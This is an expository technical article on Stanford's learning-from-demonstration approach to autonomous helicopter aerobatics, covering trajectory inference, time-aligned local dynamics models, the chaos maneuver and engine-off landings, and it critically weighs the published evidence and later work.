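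#### Why the trajectory can't simply be chosen along with the variances

Searching for the most likely combination of trajectory and noise variances would produce a useless answer with an infinite likelihood.

In a case with one quantity, the baseline model predicts a value of 0, a recording shows 3, and the noise in the recording has a variance of 1. The true value z and the variance v of the model's error are both unknown. Setting z to exactly 0, as the model predicts, and shrinking v toward zero makes the likelihood grow without limit. The Gaussian density of the model's error at its center is 1/√(2πv), which is 0.4 when v is 1, 4 when v is 0.01, and 40 when v is 0.0001. With z at 0, the recording has a density of only 0.0044, but this doesn't change as v shrinks, so it can't offset the growth.

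For the helicopter, the corresponding solution is a trajectory that follows the crude dynamics model perfectly. The pilot's flights would barely influence it, because the algorithm would treat all their departures from the model as noise.

Abbeel and colleagues avoid this by marginalizing out the trajectory, which means adding up the probabilities of all possible trajectories instead of choosing one. The area under a bell curve is always 1, so making the curve taller also makes it narrower and gains nothing. In the example, summing over all values of z gives the recording a variance of v + 1 around the model's prediction. Its density is 0.0044 when v is 0 and reaches a maximum of 0.081 when v is 8. The best explanation is now that the model's prediction was poor, which is sensible when the only measurement is so far from it. The σ² in the variance formula is there for the same reason.

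Listgarten and colleagues had done the reverse, adding up the probabilities of all possible alignments and choosing the single best latent trace. This didn't cause the same problem because they didn't estimate the strength of the penalty on jumps in the trace along with the trace itself. They either set it to zero or chose the value that best predicted recordings they had held back. The Stanford group, however, wanted to learn from the same flights how far to trust its dynamics model.

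#### Lining up the flights

Step 4 searches for the time indices that best match one demonstration to the estimated trajectory. In an invented example, the intended pitch angle rises 10 degrees at each point, from 0 degrees at point 0 to 70 degrees at point 7.

| Recorded moment | Recorded pitch | Evenly spaced match | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | Point 0 (0°) | Point 0 (0°) |
| 1 | 31° | Point 2 (20°) | Point 3 (30°) |
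| 2 | 49° | Point 4 (40°) | Point 5 (50°) |
| 3 | 61° | Point 6 (60°) | Point 6 (60°) |

The pilot pitched quickly at first and then slowed down. The squared errors total 203 with evenly spaced indices, but only 3 when the indices advance by 3 points, then 2, then 1.

A computer can't try every possibility on a real flight. A recording with 1,000 moments has more than 10⁴⁷⁶ possible alignments, since each step can be any of three lengths. Dynamic time warping finds the best one by building on shorter solutions. Let best(j, t) be the highest score for the first part of the recording if moment j corresponds to point t. Then

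best(j, t) = fit(j, t) + the largest of [log dᵢ + best(j − 1, t − i)] for i = 1, 2, 3.

Here fit(j, t) is the log-likelihood of the recorded state at moment j if the intended state is the one at point t. The term log dᵢ gives a lower score to step lengths that the pilot rarely needs. The index can reach point 6, for example, only from point 3, 4 or 5, and the computer has already calculated the best score for each. After the last moment, it picks the highest score and traces the choices back to the start.

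With 2,000 points on the intended trajectory, this takes about six million comparisons. The group reduced that number further by considering only points within a fixed distance of the evenly spaced match. Speech researchers developed the method in the 1970s, and biologists use an equivalent one, the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, to compare protein sequences.

The calculation works because the estimated trajectory stays fixed during this step, so each demonstration can be aligned separately and the score for each moment depends only on the moment before. But the quantity the algorithm is meant to maximize depends on all possible trajectories. The best match for one moment then depends on how every other moment in every demonstration lines up, and no efficient method of this kind exists. Abbeel and colleagues therefore acknowledge that realigning the flights might not improve that quantity, but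 they report that the approximation worked very well in their experiments.

The starting alignment can also affect later ones. If two rocking motions start out a quarter of a second apart, their average is weaker than either but still has clear peaks, and realignment can move both flights toward those peaks. If they start out half a second apart, the average is flat, so the pitch angle can't guide the realignment. The dynamics model and the other recorded quantities may still help, but the evenly spaced starting alignment needs to be roughly right. Every recording also has to start at the same stage of the maneuver, because the model fixes the first time index at zero.

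### What people still had to decide

The researchers gave the algorithm only the pilot's better flights, typically about five out of ten. The algorithm could not measure how good a flight was, so a badly flown flip would initially have counted as much as a good one, although the position drift and time indices could have accounted for some of its faults.

Using five flights instead of one reduces independent errors by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. It doesn't reduce an error that the pilot makes every time. If the pilot habitually loses an extra meter of height in each flip, the loss appears in all five recordings, and the algorithm will infer that it was intended.

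Some apparent imperfections, such as the loss of height in a flip, are unavoidable, so the algorithm has to keep them. The dynamics model helps it do this, but can't distinguish a pilot's habit from a deliberate choice when the helicopter could have flown either way, so in those cases someone has to supply advice.

Coates and colleagues gave two kinds of advice. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, they added the observation

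0 = p(zₜ) + noise,

where p(zₜ) is the intended position and 0 is the spot where the helicopter should stay. They compare this to what an instructor tells a novice pilot about the maneuver.

For the first airshow, they specified that the loops, stall turns and split-S should all lie in a single vertical plane. The hurricanes had to lie in a horizontal plane, and the knife-edge, a pass with the helicopter on its side, in a vertical one. These observations have the form

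c = N·p(zₜ) + noise,

where N is a direction at right angles to the plane and c fixes the plane's location. If a vertical plane runs north to south 3 meters east of the origin, N points east and c is 3. The advice then concerns only the helicopter's eastward position. It doesn't affect the shape of the path within the plane.

The method also assumes only one intended trajectory. If the pilot tried a tight loop in some flights and a wide one in others, the algorithm would still fit a single loop to all of them. Listgarten's 2006 thesis, *Analysis of sibling time series data*, extended the alignment model to several classes of recordings, with a separate latent trace for each. The helicopter group needed this less because it could ask its pilot to fly the same maneuver every time.

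Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007) had also combined time-warped demonstrations to teach a humanoid robot. Coates and colleagues note that this method didn't take the robot's dynamics into account and had no clear way to include advice. Dynamics and advice matter more for a helicopter than for a slow-moving robot arm, since a helicopter can't stop partway through a flip.

### Rounder loops than the pilot flew

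The algorithm's effect is clearest in the first airshow's two loops. Coates and colleagues plotted the pilot's flights together with the inferred trajectory, from the side and from above. The pilot's loops varied in shape and position, while the inferred loops were rounder and more alike.

Seen from above, the inferred path also kept close to a vertical plane, as the advice required. The advice did not require the loops to be round or to match each other, but combining the flights produced both properties. If a loop is too flat at the top in one flight and too narrow in another, the combined loop can be nearly round once the algorithm has lined up the tops.

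This is good evidence that the method removes at least some of the pilot's mistakes, because aerobatic loops are supposed to be round. But the comparison is only visual, and Coates and colleagues don't give a numerical measure of roundness. They also don't compare the result with the algorithm's output without advice, without the drift term, or with all ten flights, so it is difficult to say how much each part contributed. The pilot's true intention can't be observed, so the inferred path can be judged only by its quality and by the flights it makes possible.

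Coates and colleagues posted videos on their project page that let readers check the alignment. The videos replay the pilot's flights before and after alignment and show the inferred trajectory as a white helicopter. Coates and colleagues report similar results for the other maneuvers and for other parts of the helicopter's state.

Aligning the flights also made the baseline model's mistakes easier to locate. The errors in its predictions of vertical acceleration had appeared at different times in different flights, so the researchers needed the alignment to see exactly how large the errors were at each point of the trajectory.

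## Correcting the model along the trajectory and refining it in flight

With the pilot's flights lined up in time, the Stanford group could see that the baseline model made large errors in vertical acceleration at the same points in every flight, so they could correct for them. In the first 40 seconds of the first airshow, the errors were roughly −1g to −2g. Coates and colleagues calculated each error as the recorded value minus the predicted one, and their model's vertical axis points down through the helicopter's belly, so a negative error means the rotor pulled harder than predicted. This was probably due in part to the extra lift at speed, which the baseline model ignores.

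### Using time in place of airflow

The group couldn't easily measure the state of the air, the blades or the control motors, but it could take advantage of the pilot flying the same maneuver each time.

If the helicopter is always pulling out of the same dive 12 seconds into an airshow, after the same few seconds of stick movements, then its blades, its motors and the air around it will be in roughly the same state each time. The model can include their usual effect in its coefficients for the 12-second point, without representing any of them.

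The group therefore kept the baseline model's equations but fitted a separate set of coefficients for each moment of the maneuver. In fitting the model for moment t, it gave data from moment t′ the weight

W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²).

Both times refer to the inferred trajectory, so they already allow for differences in the pilot's timing. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance in time, and was typically between one and two seconds. With a bandwidth of 1.5 seconds, the weights are:

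| Distance from moment t | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.78 |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.37 |
| 3 seconds | 0.02 |
| 4.5 seconds | 0.0001 |

The fit minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, so an error 1.5 seconds from t counts about a third as much as an equal error at t. With this weighting, each demonstration contributes the equivalent of 2.7 seconds of data at full weight. Five demonstrations contribute about 13 seconds, compared with the 20 minutes of flight used for the baseline model.

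A narrower bandwidth would make the model more specific to its moment but leave it with less data, while a wider one would mix in data from parts of the maneuver where the air behaves differently. Even a bandwidth of 1.5 seconds is long for some aerobatic maneuvers. If a helicopter flips once a second, data from half a flip away still has a weight of 0.89, so the local models for upright and inverted flight are almost identical. They can describe the disturbed air around a helicopter that has been flipping in place for several seconds, but they can't correct an error that comes and goes within one rotation.

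The flights have to be aligned first, because fitting the model by clock time would combine data from different parts of a maneuver. Coates and colleagues note that other researchers, including An, Atkeson and Hollerbach in their 1988 work on robot arms, had fitted models to points along a trajectory. Those methods didn't align several trajectories in time and combine their data.

### Fitting the models before the flight

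A more flexible alternative is locally weighted regression, which fits a new model every time the controller needs a prediction. It gives the most weight to recorded moments whose recent history resembles the helicopter's current situation. Its predictions could therefore reflect what the helicopter has been doing, even if a gust has pushed it off the usual path.

But the computer would have to do the fitting in flight. The controller needed about 52,000 predictions a second, which leaves 19 microseconds for each. Abbeel and colleagues concluded that searching the recordings and solving a regression would take much too long, even with data structures designed for fast searches.

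Weights that depend only on time don't have this problem, because the computer can fit all the models before takeoff and look up the one it needs in flight. Even with a new model every hundredth of a second, a minute of flight requires only 6,000 sets of fifteen coefficients.

Like a perfect hover, such a short stretch of flight is hard to fit a model to because the state and controls may hardly vary. Suppose the pilot holds the collective at 0.5 throughout a climb in every flight, and the downward acceleration is always 5 meters per second squared lower than the baseline model predicts. Lowering either the constant D₄ by 5 or the collective's coefficient C₄ by 10 would correct the prediction.

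The choice affects the controller. If C₄ starts at −20, as in the invented log used earlier to fit the baseline model, lowering it to −30 makes the collective seem 50 percent more effective. A controller designed with that value would move the collective too little when correcting the helicopter's height.

The group dealt with this by pulling the local coefficients toward the baseline model's. A common way is to add a small penalty on the squared change in each coefficient. In the example, the combination with the smallest total penalty lowers D₄ by 4 and C₄ by 2. This still corrects the prediction, but makes the collective seem only 10 percent more effective. The general flight data, in which the pilot moved every stick, thus provides information that the demonstrations lack.

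The group used a simpler correction while inferring the trajectory, adding only a constant to each predicted acceleration. This corrects the average error at a given moment, but it doesn't change the predicted effect of moving a stick or flying slightly too fast. Those effects determine how strongly a feedback controller should react, and the local coefficients can adjust them. The group could have fitted the local models during the alignment too, but this would have taken more computation and made little difference to the result.

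### From the tic-toc to a whole airshow

The new controllers flew almost perfectly in the simulator. This was expected, because the simulator used the same local models as the controllers, and both the models and the target trajectory came from the same recordings. Only real flights could test whether the models were accurate.

The clearest result was the tic-toc, which succeeded on the first attempt after the hand-written versions had all failed.

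During in-place rolls, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position in the plane perpendicular to the axis of rotation was about 2.3 meters (less than two helicopter lengths), down from 4.6 meters (more than three) with the 2006 method. The controller also used less collective, which Coates and colleagues treat as a rough measure of the energy the maneuver used. Flips improved in both respects too, but the group reports no figures for them. The new method changed both the target and the model, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of the two changes.

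In the first airshow, a longer test, the helicopter flew without stopping through a split-S, a snap roll, a stall turn, a loop, a loop with a pirouette, a stall turn with a pirouette, a hurricane, a knife-edge, flips and rolls, a tic-toc and an inverted hover. The first three were the maneuvers MIT's helicopter had flown, and Coates and colleagues fitted them into the first ten seconds for comparison. Unlike MIT's controller, the Stanford controller had to begin each maneuver with whatever error the previous one had left.

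On its first autonomous airshow, the helicopter had a root-mean-square position error of 3.29 meters. Some of this error may have come from timing, since the target specifies where the helicopter should be at each moment. A helicopter flying exactly the right path at 10 meters per second, but a third of a second late, is 3.3 meters from its target.

### Learning from the computer's own flights

The group then added the autonomous flight data to the local models, recomputed the controller and flew again. This reduced the position error to 1.75 meters. The squared error, which the controller is designed to minimize, fell by a factor of 3.5.

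The inferred trajectory combines several of the pilot's flights, so nobody had flown that exact path before the computer did. The first local models had to rely on the pilot's recordings of nearby paths. But the computer flew close to the target trajectory every time, so each of its flights added data where the controller needed the model to be accurate.

Coates and colleagues don't report how many flights the improvement took, or how much the error varied between flights with the same model. Some of the difference between the two figures could therefore be due to wind or chance. The procedure resembles the group's 2005 method for learning from test flights.

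Abbeel and colleagues report that adjusting the model after a flight removed many errors caused by wind or modest changes to the aircraft. They compare this adjustment to the short "feeling out" period a human pilot needs when the helicopter has changed.

A local model can learn the effect of a steady wind because the helicopter has nearly the same orientation at the same point of every flight. A west wind that pushes against its left side at 12 seconds will do so again in the next flight, and the constant terms for that moment can account for the push. But some of these corrections may be wrong on a day when the wind comes from the east.

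### The claim to have outflown the pilot

The group's claims about how the autonomous helicopter compared with its pilot vary in strength. The abstract of the 2008 paper and Coates and colleagues' project page both say that its performance exceeded the pilot's demonstrations "in all cases". The introduction of the 2008 paper and the abstract of the 2010 paper say that the controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better. The conclusion of the 2010 paper is more cautious and rates the helicopter as equal to expert human pilots.

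The evidence in the 2010 paper is mainly plots of the rolls, flips, tic-tocs and both airshows. Each plot shows three of the pilot's demonstrations, the target trajectory and one autonomous flight the researchers considered representative. The autonomous flights follow the target closely, and usually more consistently than the pilot's do. Garett Oku, who flew the demonstrations, agreed that the controller had performed better than he had.

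Judging by closeness to the target is slightly unfair to the pilot. The computer was penalized for every departure from the target, but the algorithm constructed the target from the pilot's flights after he had flown them. If he deliberately flew a loop a little wider in one demonstration, the plot shows this as an error.

Oku's opinion partly addresses this problem, since he knew better than anyone what he had been trying to fly. He also had no obvious reason to underrate his own flying. But he had built the helicopters and worked with the group, and he knew which flights were the computer's. A stronger test would have been to have independent aerobatics judges score videos without knowing who was flying. The group didn't report such a test, and it compared the computer with only one pilot.

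The plots support the narrower claim that the computer repeated maneuvers more consistently than Oku, the pilot who demonstrated them. Consistency is an important part of aerobatic skill, especially in maneuvers like flips and tic-tocs that are supposed to stay in one place. But the computer was reproducing a routine that Oku had already flown about ten times, and unlike him, it couldn't have made up a new one on the spot.

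### Accurate near one trajectory only

The local models work only while time is a good substitute for the state of the air. If the helicopter enters a loop much faster than it did in the demonstrations, or flies it right after a hurricane maneuver instead of a stall turn, the air 12 seconds into the trajectory will be different. The coefficients for that time may then be worse than the baseline model's. The same can happen if a gust pushes the helicopter far from its path.

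The pilot demonstrated each airshow as a whole, so the airshows don't show that the group had overcome this limit. The algorithm treated each one as a single long trajectory, including the transitions. Changing the order of the maneuvers would have required new demonstrations, or at least new transitions.

Abbeel and colleagues proposed building a library of short maneuvers from which a planner could assemble any flight. The planner would need rules about which maneuvers can follow which, and for these they cited work by Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron. This approach would require fewer demonstrations, but each maneuver would still have its own local models.

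In *Learning Quadrotor Dynamics Using Neural Network for Flight Control*, Bansal, Akametalu and colleagues (2016) similarly criticized earlier learning methods for helicopters and quadrotors (four-rotor aircraft). These methods improve performance on particular trajectories, but it isn't clear how to use what they learn to design controllers for other trajectories.

### Replacing the clock with recent history

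A more general model needs a source of information about the air other than the time. In *Deep learning helicopter dynamics models*, Punjani and Abbeel (2015) predicted the helicopter's acceleration from its states and controls over the last half second of flight. In any maneuver, this history can indicate whether the helicopter has been falling through its own downwash. Their slides credit the underlying idea, that similar trajectories have similar dynamics, to the 2010 helicopter paper.

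The model is a neural network made of rectified linear units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. While the same units remain active, the network is a linear function of its inputs. When the helicopter's recent history changes enough to switch some units on or off, a different linear function applies. Like the Stanford method, the network therefore contains many local models, but it learns from the data when to use each one, so nobody has to align the flights or label the maneuvers.

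Punjani and Abbeel trained and tested the network on recordings that the Stanford group had made in August 2008 and published for other researchers. According to Stanford University's *Dataset description*, the recordings range from basic hovering to maneuvers such as chaos and tic-tocs. On data held back from training, the network predicted accelerations considerably better than three simpler models: a linear acceleration model, and linear and quadratic models with lagged inputs. In his Berkeley master's thesis, *Machine Learning for Helicopter Dynamics Models*, Punjani puts the improvement over the previous best methods at 58 percent overall and 60 percent for vertical acceleration, which was the hardest to predict.

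Punjani and Abbeel's poster ranks the maneuvers by overall prediction error. Both the network and the linear acceleration model did worst on aggressive freestyle flying, chaos and tic-tocs.

The three simpler models did not include the Stanford group's time-indexed models, so the results don't show that the network would beat a local model on a maneuver the pilot had demonstrated several times, the situation the Stanford group designed its method for. The results also measure prediction on recorded flights, not control, and *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) cautions that good predictions of this kind don't establish that a controller will be stable.

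### Learned corrections and better physics since 2015

Several later projects kept a physical model and learned only a correction to it, much as the Stanford group pulled its local models toward a baseline. Stewart, Brown and Benedict (2026), in *Flight Dynamics Modeling of a Lift-plus-Cruise Unmanned Aerial Vehicle with Experimental Validation*, started with a physical model that was accurate in hover but less accurate at higher forward speeds. A neural network trained on 12 minutes of flight data reduced the model's error by 74 percent. Bergamasco, Mamino and Maisano (2025), in *Bridging The Gap*, corrected a linear helicopter model by adjusting only the strength and delay of its inputs and outputs. They did this partly because improving the physics often takes longer than a helicopter's development schedule allows.

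Other researchers have tried to model the missing parts of the state directly. *System Identification Driven High-Performance Controller Design For An Agile Small Rotorcraft UAV* (2025) describes a physical model that includes the flapping of the rotor blades and the state of the engine. The controller based on it made a small unmanned rotorcraft much more agile and precise. This approach doesn't depend on repeating a maneuver, but engineers must know which hidden quantities matter and write equations for them.

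Alexander and Alieh (2026), in *Identification of NRC Bell 412 Advanced System Research Aircraft Hingeless Rotor System*, used neural networks to predict the bending of a full-sized helicopter's blades. Their best result explained 94 percent of the variation in one measurement, but a test that split the data by time gave only 33 percent, or 64 percent after averaging several networks. Neighboring moments of a flight are so similar that a model can look much better than it is unless the test data comes from a separate stretch of time.

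Much of the recent work on learned flight models uses quadrotors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PI-WAN*, also gave a network the aircraft's recent flight history, but penalized predictions that violated physical principles, because purely learned models tend to fail in conditions outside their training data. In real flights, their controller, which used the predictions to plan ahead, followed its path more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

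Reinforcement learning offers a way to fly aerobatics without an accurate model. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a drone controller on an idealized model whose properties varied at random, so that the controller learned to tolerate the model's errors. It then flew on a real drone without further training. The controller in *TACO* (2025) performed single, double and triple flips without a dynamically feasible target trajectory. The Stanford group had needed several demonstrations to obtain one. Both projects used multirotor drones, which are mechanically much simpler than a helicopter with cyclic and collective controls, so it isn't clear how well these methods would work on the Stanford aircraft.

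## Extending the method to chaos, engine-off landings and adjustable maneuvers

Inferred targets and local models were enough for every maneuver in the two airshows, but not for chaos, in which the helicopter flips in place while spinning about its vertical axis. According to Stanford's project page, the first video of an autonomous chaos dates from November 2007, the same month as the first airshow. The group didn't publish its solution until 2010.

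### Why the spin was too fast

Abbeel and colleagues attribute the failure to the continuous high rotation rate, which made the nonlinearities too large and unpredictable for their usual controller. That controller uses linear approximations that are accurate only while the helicopter's heading is close to the target's. In the 2006 funnel, a quarter-second delay put the heading off by 15 degrees. In their chaos maneuver, the helicopter turned 320 degrees per second, so the same delay would put the heading off by 80 degrees. A cyclic movement meant to tilt the rotor north would then tilt it almost due east or west. The controller planned two seconds ahead in flight, and in that time the helicopter would turn nearly twice around.

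The helicopter's heading doesn't affect the direction of the main rotor's thrust, so a controller that tilts the rotor disk correctly can mostly ignore which way the nose points.

### Controlling only the rotor disk

The group therefore separated the rotation about the vertical axis from the other five kinds of motion. Abbeel and colleagues say that feedback linearization, a technique for making a nonlinear system behave like a linear one, loosely inspired this approach. It works as follows:

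1. Remove the spin from the target. Any change in orientation over one time step is equivalent to a tilt about some axis in the plane of the rotor disk, combined with a turn about the helicopter's vertical axis. Keep the tilts and drop the turns.
2. Remove the spin from the dynamics model and the cost function in the same way. A helicopter without a nose has no forward or sideways direction, so the two cyclic controls no longer have a clear meaning. Replace them and the rudder with angular accelerations about three axes fixed to the ground.
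3. Run Gauss-Newton LQR, the group's usual control algorithm, on this simplified problem. Add up the resulting accelerations over time to get the rotation rates that the helicopter should have.
4. Convert these rates from the ground's axes to the helicopter's. A separate controller for each axis then moves the cyclic or rudder to reach the required rate.
5. Choose any rate of spin for the vertical axis, and adjust the other two rates for the turning that takes place within each control step.

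Step 2 leaves the algorithm with three angular accelerations but only two directions of tilt to control. Acceleration about the helicopter's vertical axis has no effect in the simplified model, but the cost function still penalizes it, so the algorithm never uses it.

The helicopter was nearly symmetrical about its vertical axis. In the model the group fitted for engine-off landings, the drag coefficient was −0.05 for forward motion and −0.06 for sideways motion, and the damping coefficient was −5.74 for roll and −5.32 for pitch. The direction of the tail rotor's sideways push depends on the heading, but a helicopter spinning at 320 degrees per second turns full circle every 1.1 seconds, so much of the push's effect should cancel out.

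### The eight-degree correction

The adjustment in step 5 is necessary because the cyclic acts along axes attached to the helicopter. The computer sent new commands 20 times a second and held them constant in between. During each of those intervals, the helicopter turned

320 degrees per second × 1/20 second = 16 degrees.

Suppose the rotor should tilt north and the helicopter is spinning clockwise, seen from above. A command that points north at the start of the interval points 16 degrees east of north at the end, so on average it tilts the rotor in a direction 8 degrees too far east. If the computer aims 8 degrees west of north instead, the command swings from 8 degrees west to 8 degrees east, and its average direction is north. The general formula is

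corrected rates = R(−½ωΔt) × uncorrected rates,

where ω is the rate of spin, Δt is the length of the interval, and R(θ) rotates a direction in the plane of the rotor disk by the angle θ. The swing also weakens the command slightly, but only by about 0.3 percent.

An error of 8 degrees sends 14 percent of each tilt sideways, always to the same side of the intended tilt. During a flip, this would move the rotor's axis about 12 degrees out of the plane of the flip within a quarter of a rotation, unless feedback corrected it.

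### A chaos that nobody demonstrated

The group first used the modified controller for ordinary maneuvers, including flips and rolls. With a target spin of zero, the tail drifted slowly during a series of flips, so the helicopter's body gradually changed from flipping to rolling, although the rotor disk kept turning over about the same axis.

To fly a chaos, the researchers took the target trajectory from the pilot's in-place flips and set the spin to a constant 320 degrees per second. The pilot never demonstrated a chaos for this purpose.

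This division also avoids the rhythm that human pilots tend to fall into, because the spin doesn't depend on the flipping. If each flip took exactly one second, the helicopter would turn 320 degrees per flip, 40 degrees short of a full circle. Each flip would therefore begin with the nose pointing in a new direction, and the pattern would repeat only after nine flips. Small variations in speed would make even that repetition inexact.

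Recordings of chaos might have been a poor source for a target trajectory anyway. The algorithm that infers this trajectory assumes that every demonstration is a version of the same flight, but two good performances of chaos can combine the flips and the spin quite differently.

Abbeel and colleagues plotted the controls, rotation rates and position for one chaos maneuver lasting roughly 45 seconds. They don't give a position error, a success rate or a comparison with a human pilot. Their results show that the helicopter could keep up the maneuver, but provide less evidence about its quality than the results for rolls or the first airshow.

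### Landing without the engine

Pilots use autorotation when the engine or tail rotor fails. If the tail rotor fails, the engine's torque spins the helicopter about its vertical axis because nothing counters it. Disengaging the engine removes the torque, but the pilot then has to land without power.

The energy for the landing comes from height. The group's helicopter weighed about 5.5 kilograms with its instruments, so descending at 5 meters per second released energy at about 270 watts. Some of that energy keeps the rotor turning against the drag on its blades. Forward speed also helps. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a helicopter in autorotation descends fast at zero airspeed and most slowly at about 50 to 60 knots, depending on the type. Those figures are for full-sized helicopters, and the Stanford model glided at about 16 knots.

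Abbeel and colleagues recorded several of their pilot's autorotations and split each one into three phases. They then gave the controller a separate target for each phase:

| Phase | Begins | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Glide | When the engine disengages | Rotor at 1,150 rpm, 8 m/s forward, 5 m/s down, body level |
| Flare | 9 meters above the ground | The pilot's best flare, slowed down |
| Landing | 0.5 meters above the ground | Zero velocity, body level |

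The glide is a steady condition, so a few numbers are enough to specify it. The group chose them from typical values in the pilot's glides. The landing is equally simple to specify, because the controller tries to hover. With the engine disengaged, the rotor gradually slows and the helicopter sinks the last half meter to the ground.

The flare needs a full trajectory, because pitch, speed and height all change during it. The group took the pilot's single best flare and slowed it down so that the helicopter would have no horizontal velocity at the end, although the algorithm for combining several demonstrations was an obvious alternative.

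For engine-off landings, the Stanford team had the computer flare more slowly than the pilot did. The pilot could judge the helicopter's distance from the ground more accurately than the computer could, so it was safer for him to come in fast and pitch back at just the right moment to turn forward speed into rotor speed. The computer was better at measuring and controlling rotor speed, so it didn't need as much forward speed in reserve and was safer with a slower flare. Even a perfect estimate of the pilot's intended trajectory would have included the faster flare, which the computer didn't need and might have carried out badly.

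### Adding the rotor to the model

In powered flight, a governor holds the rotor at a nearly constant speed, so the baseline model can leave that speed out. In autorotation, the speed varies, and it determines how much control the pilot has. The group added a sensor on the rotor shaft to measure it and a sonar unit to measure the distance to the ground. They also added the rotor speed, Ω, to the model's state, with its own equation:

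dΩ/dt = D₅ + C₅Ω + E₅u₄ + F₅√(U² + V²) + G₅(u₁² + u₂²) + ε₇.

The other symbols mean the same as in the baseline model. The first two terms describe how the rotor approaches a steady speed when nothing else changes. The third accounts for the collective, because blades at a steeper angle meet more air resistance. The fourth accounts for the helicopter's horizontal speed. The cyclic inputs are squared because moving the stick left has the same effect on the rotor's speed as moving it right.

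The published equation has no term for the rate of descent, which is surprising because air flowing up through the blades drives the rotor. Abbeel and colleagues also list one more fitted value than the equation has coefficients, so the printed version may be missing a term. The fitted model still closely reproduced the measured rotor speed in a simulation of a typical descent.

In each of the other equations that contains a control input, the model multiplies that input by Ω. A stick movement at 1,150 rpm therefore has 68 percent of its effect at 1,700 rpm, the group's normal rotor speed for these experiments. The vertical equation also gained a term for horizontal speed.

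In autorotation, the large stick movements usually used to fit a model drain energy from the rotor and can make the helicopter impossible to control. Because multiplying by Ω accounts for rotor speed explicitly, the group could fit these equations to powered flights, in which large movements are safe, and still use them with the engine off. Only the rotor equation depended on autorotation data. The pilot flew 10 minutes of autorotations with small, gentle control sweeps, and 10 minutes of powered sweeps for each control. The group then fitted the coefficients by least squares.

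The air under the rotor changes the helicopter's behavior within about two rotor spans of the ground, or roughly 3 meters for this model. The group found this effect difficult to model, partly because large control movements are dangerous so close to the ground. They settled for applying a constant correction, estimated from flight data, to the predicted height, and this was accurate enough for landing.

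### Twenty-five landings

Each test began in an autonomous hover. The computer flew the helicopter forward for two seconds, and then the engine dropped to idle, which released the clutch and let the rotor spin freely. The helicopter landed gently and without damage in all 25 tests. Abbeel and colleagues knew of no earlier autonomous helicopter that had descended and landed this way. In separate tests of longer glides, the controller usually kept the rotor within 30 rpm of a 1,200 rpm target.

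Twenty-five landings without a failure is a much stronger record than the group published for chaos, but the true failure rate could still be substantial. If it were 11 percent, 25 straight successes would happen about one time in twenty. The tests also started from favorable conditions, with the helicopter already moving forward and the computer ready for the loss of power. During the flare, the controller tracked height and velocity but not horizontal position, so it didn't steer toward a particular landing spot.

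Later projects worked on that problem. *Small-Scale Helicopter Automatic Autorotation*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a recovery system designed to land a small unmanned helicopter at a preselected location. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot, as documented in *Autonomous Autorotation*, divides the maneuver into entry, glide, flare and touchdown, and allows gentle steering toward a suitable landing area during the glide.

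On 22 July 2023, the company Skyryse also landed a full-sized helicopter, a modified Robinson R66, using fully automated autorotation. AIN's *Skyryse Achieves First Automated Helicopter Autorotation Landing* (2023) calls this the first such landing ever, which can be true only if model helicopters are excluded.

### Maneuvers with adjustable settings

The 2008 trajectory algorithm produces one target from each set of demonstrations. Before the helicopter could fly a wider loop or a slower flip, the pilot would have to demonstrate it, because stretching an existing target doesn't generally produce a flyable one. For example, if the helicopter falls freely for a fixed fraction of each flip, doubling the flip's duration makes it fall four times as far.

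Recordings at several settings help, but simple interpolation between them still isn't exact. If a one-second flip loses 1 meter of height during this fall and a two-second flip loses 4, averaging them gives 2.5 meters for a 1.5-second flip, when the correct figure is 2.25. The error is small here, but it grows when the demonstrations are further apart, and a real maneuver has many quantities that must be consistent with one another.

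In *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* (2010), Tang, Singh, Abbeel and a fourth researcher presented an algorithm that learns adjustable versions of a maneuver from several expert demonstrations. It generates large classes of trajectories automatically, so people don't have to write a feasible target for every variation. They report that their autonomous helicopter successfully flew several adjustable aerobatic maneuvers. The abstract doesn't name those maneuvers or the quantities that could vary, and it gives no measure of accuracy, so it doesn't support a comparison with the fixed targets of 2008.

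### Joining maneuvers into missions

Adjustable maneuvers would also help the planner Abbeel and colleagues proposed for assembling whole missions from a library of short learned maneuvers. For instance, a hurricane leaves the helicopter flying fast and backward, so a flip that starts from a hover can't follow immediately. With adjustable maneuvers, the planner could change the speed or size of one maneuver to suit the next instead of adding a separate transition.

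A 2010 Virginia Tech thesis, *Maneuver-Based Motion Control of a Miniature Helicopter*, studied controllers for a similar library of maneuvers, with the sequence generated during flight. One of its two design methods accounts for uncertainty about the helicopter's state at the start of a maneuver, which matters when one maneuver directly follows another.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries* (2026), an operator combines learned maneuvers on a real drone and sets quantities such as the rotation rate or the center of a circle. One sequence starts a roll, switches after 0.1 seconds to a flip at 5 radians per second, and 0.6 seconds later switches to a circling maneuver. The drone doesn't have to finish one maneuver before starting another. At that rate, it has completed less than half of the flip when the circling command arrives. People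 still selected the maneuvers and settings by hand, which Abbeel and colleagues had wanted a planner to do.

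## How much came from trajectories, models and reward inference

Every controller the Stanford group flew needed a target trajectory, a dynamics model and a set of reward weights. The table shows where each came from. "Pilot" means the numbers came from a human pilot's recorded flights, including control sweeps. "Hand" means the researchers chose them, and "both" means they combined the two.

| Result | Target trajectory | Dynamics model | Reward weights |
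|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 flips and rolls | Hand | Pilot: control sweeps | Both: tuned by hand, with the pilot's flights as a guide |
| 2006 funnels | Hand | Pilot: sweeps and funnels, then the computer's own flights | Both: as for the flips |
| 2008 tic-toc | Both: demonstrations, plus advice to stay in place | Pilot: general flight data and tic-tocs | Both: tuned as in 2006 |
| 2008 airshows | Both: demonstrations, plus advice about some maneuvers | Pilot: general flight data and airshows, then the computer's own flights | Both: tuned as in 2006 |
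| 2008 engine-off landings | Both: the pilot's best flare, slowed down, plus chosen values for the glide and landing | Pilot: autorotations and sweeps | Probably hand |
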